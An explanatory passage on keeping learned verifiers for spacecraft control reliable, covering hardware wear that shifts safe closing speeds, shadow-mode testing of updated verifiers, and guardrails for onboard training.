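Hardware wear is easy to overlook because it happens without anyone deciding to change the spacecraft. If the inspector's braking weakens from 0.01 to 0.0085 m/s², the highest safe closing speed at 50 m falls from 1 to 0.92 m/s. A verifier with the old boundary would still accept a burn to 0.95 m/s, which is now too fast. Engineers can compare each burn in flight with its prediction and withdraw the verifier's authority when the thrust leaves the range they tested.

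After an update, the new verifier can run in shadow mode while the old one keeps its authority, so engineers can see where the two disagree on the same proposals. But the spacecraft doesn't carry out actions that the old verifier refuses, so engineers can't observe their outcomes. If the new verifier would accept one of these actions, engineers need a replay, a hardware test or a reversible trial to find out which verifier was right.

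Frequent software updates make testing in flight harder. Hobbs and colleagues expect spacecraft to move from software trained once on the ground to regular updates from the ground, and possibly to training aboard. They write that concrete testing steps for these phases are "not yet established", and that onboard training limits how much an update can be tested before it takes effect. For onboard training, they would rely heavily on watchdogs and guardrails. If one of these is a learned verifier, engineers should keep it fixed while the policy learns, and regularly test it on the policy's latest proposals.
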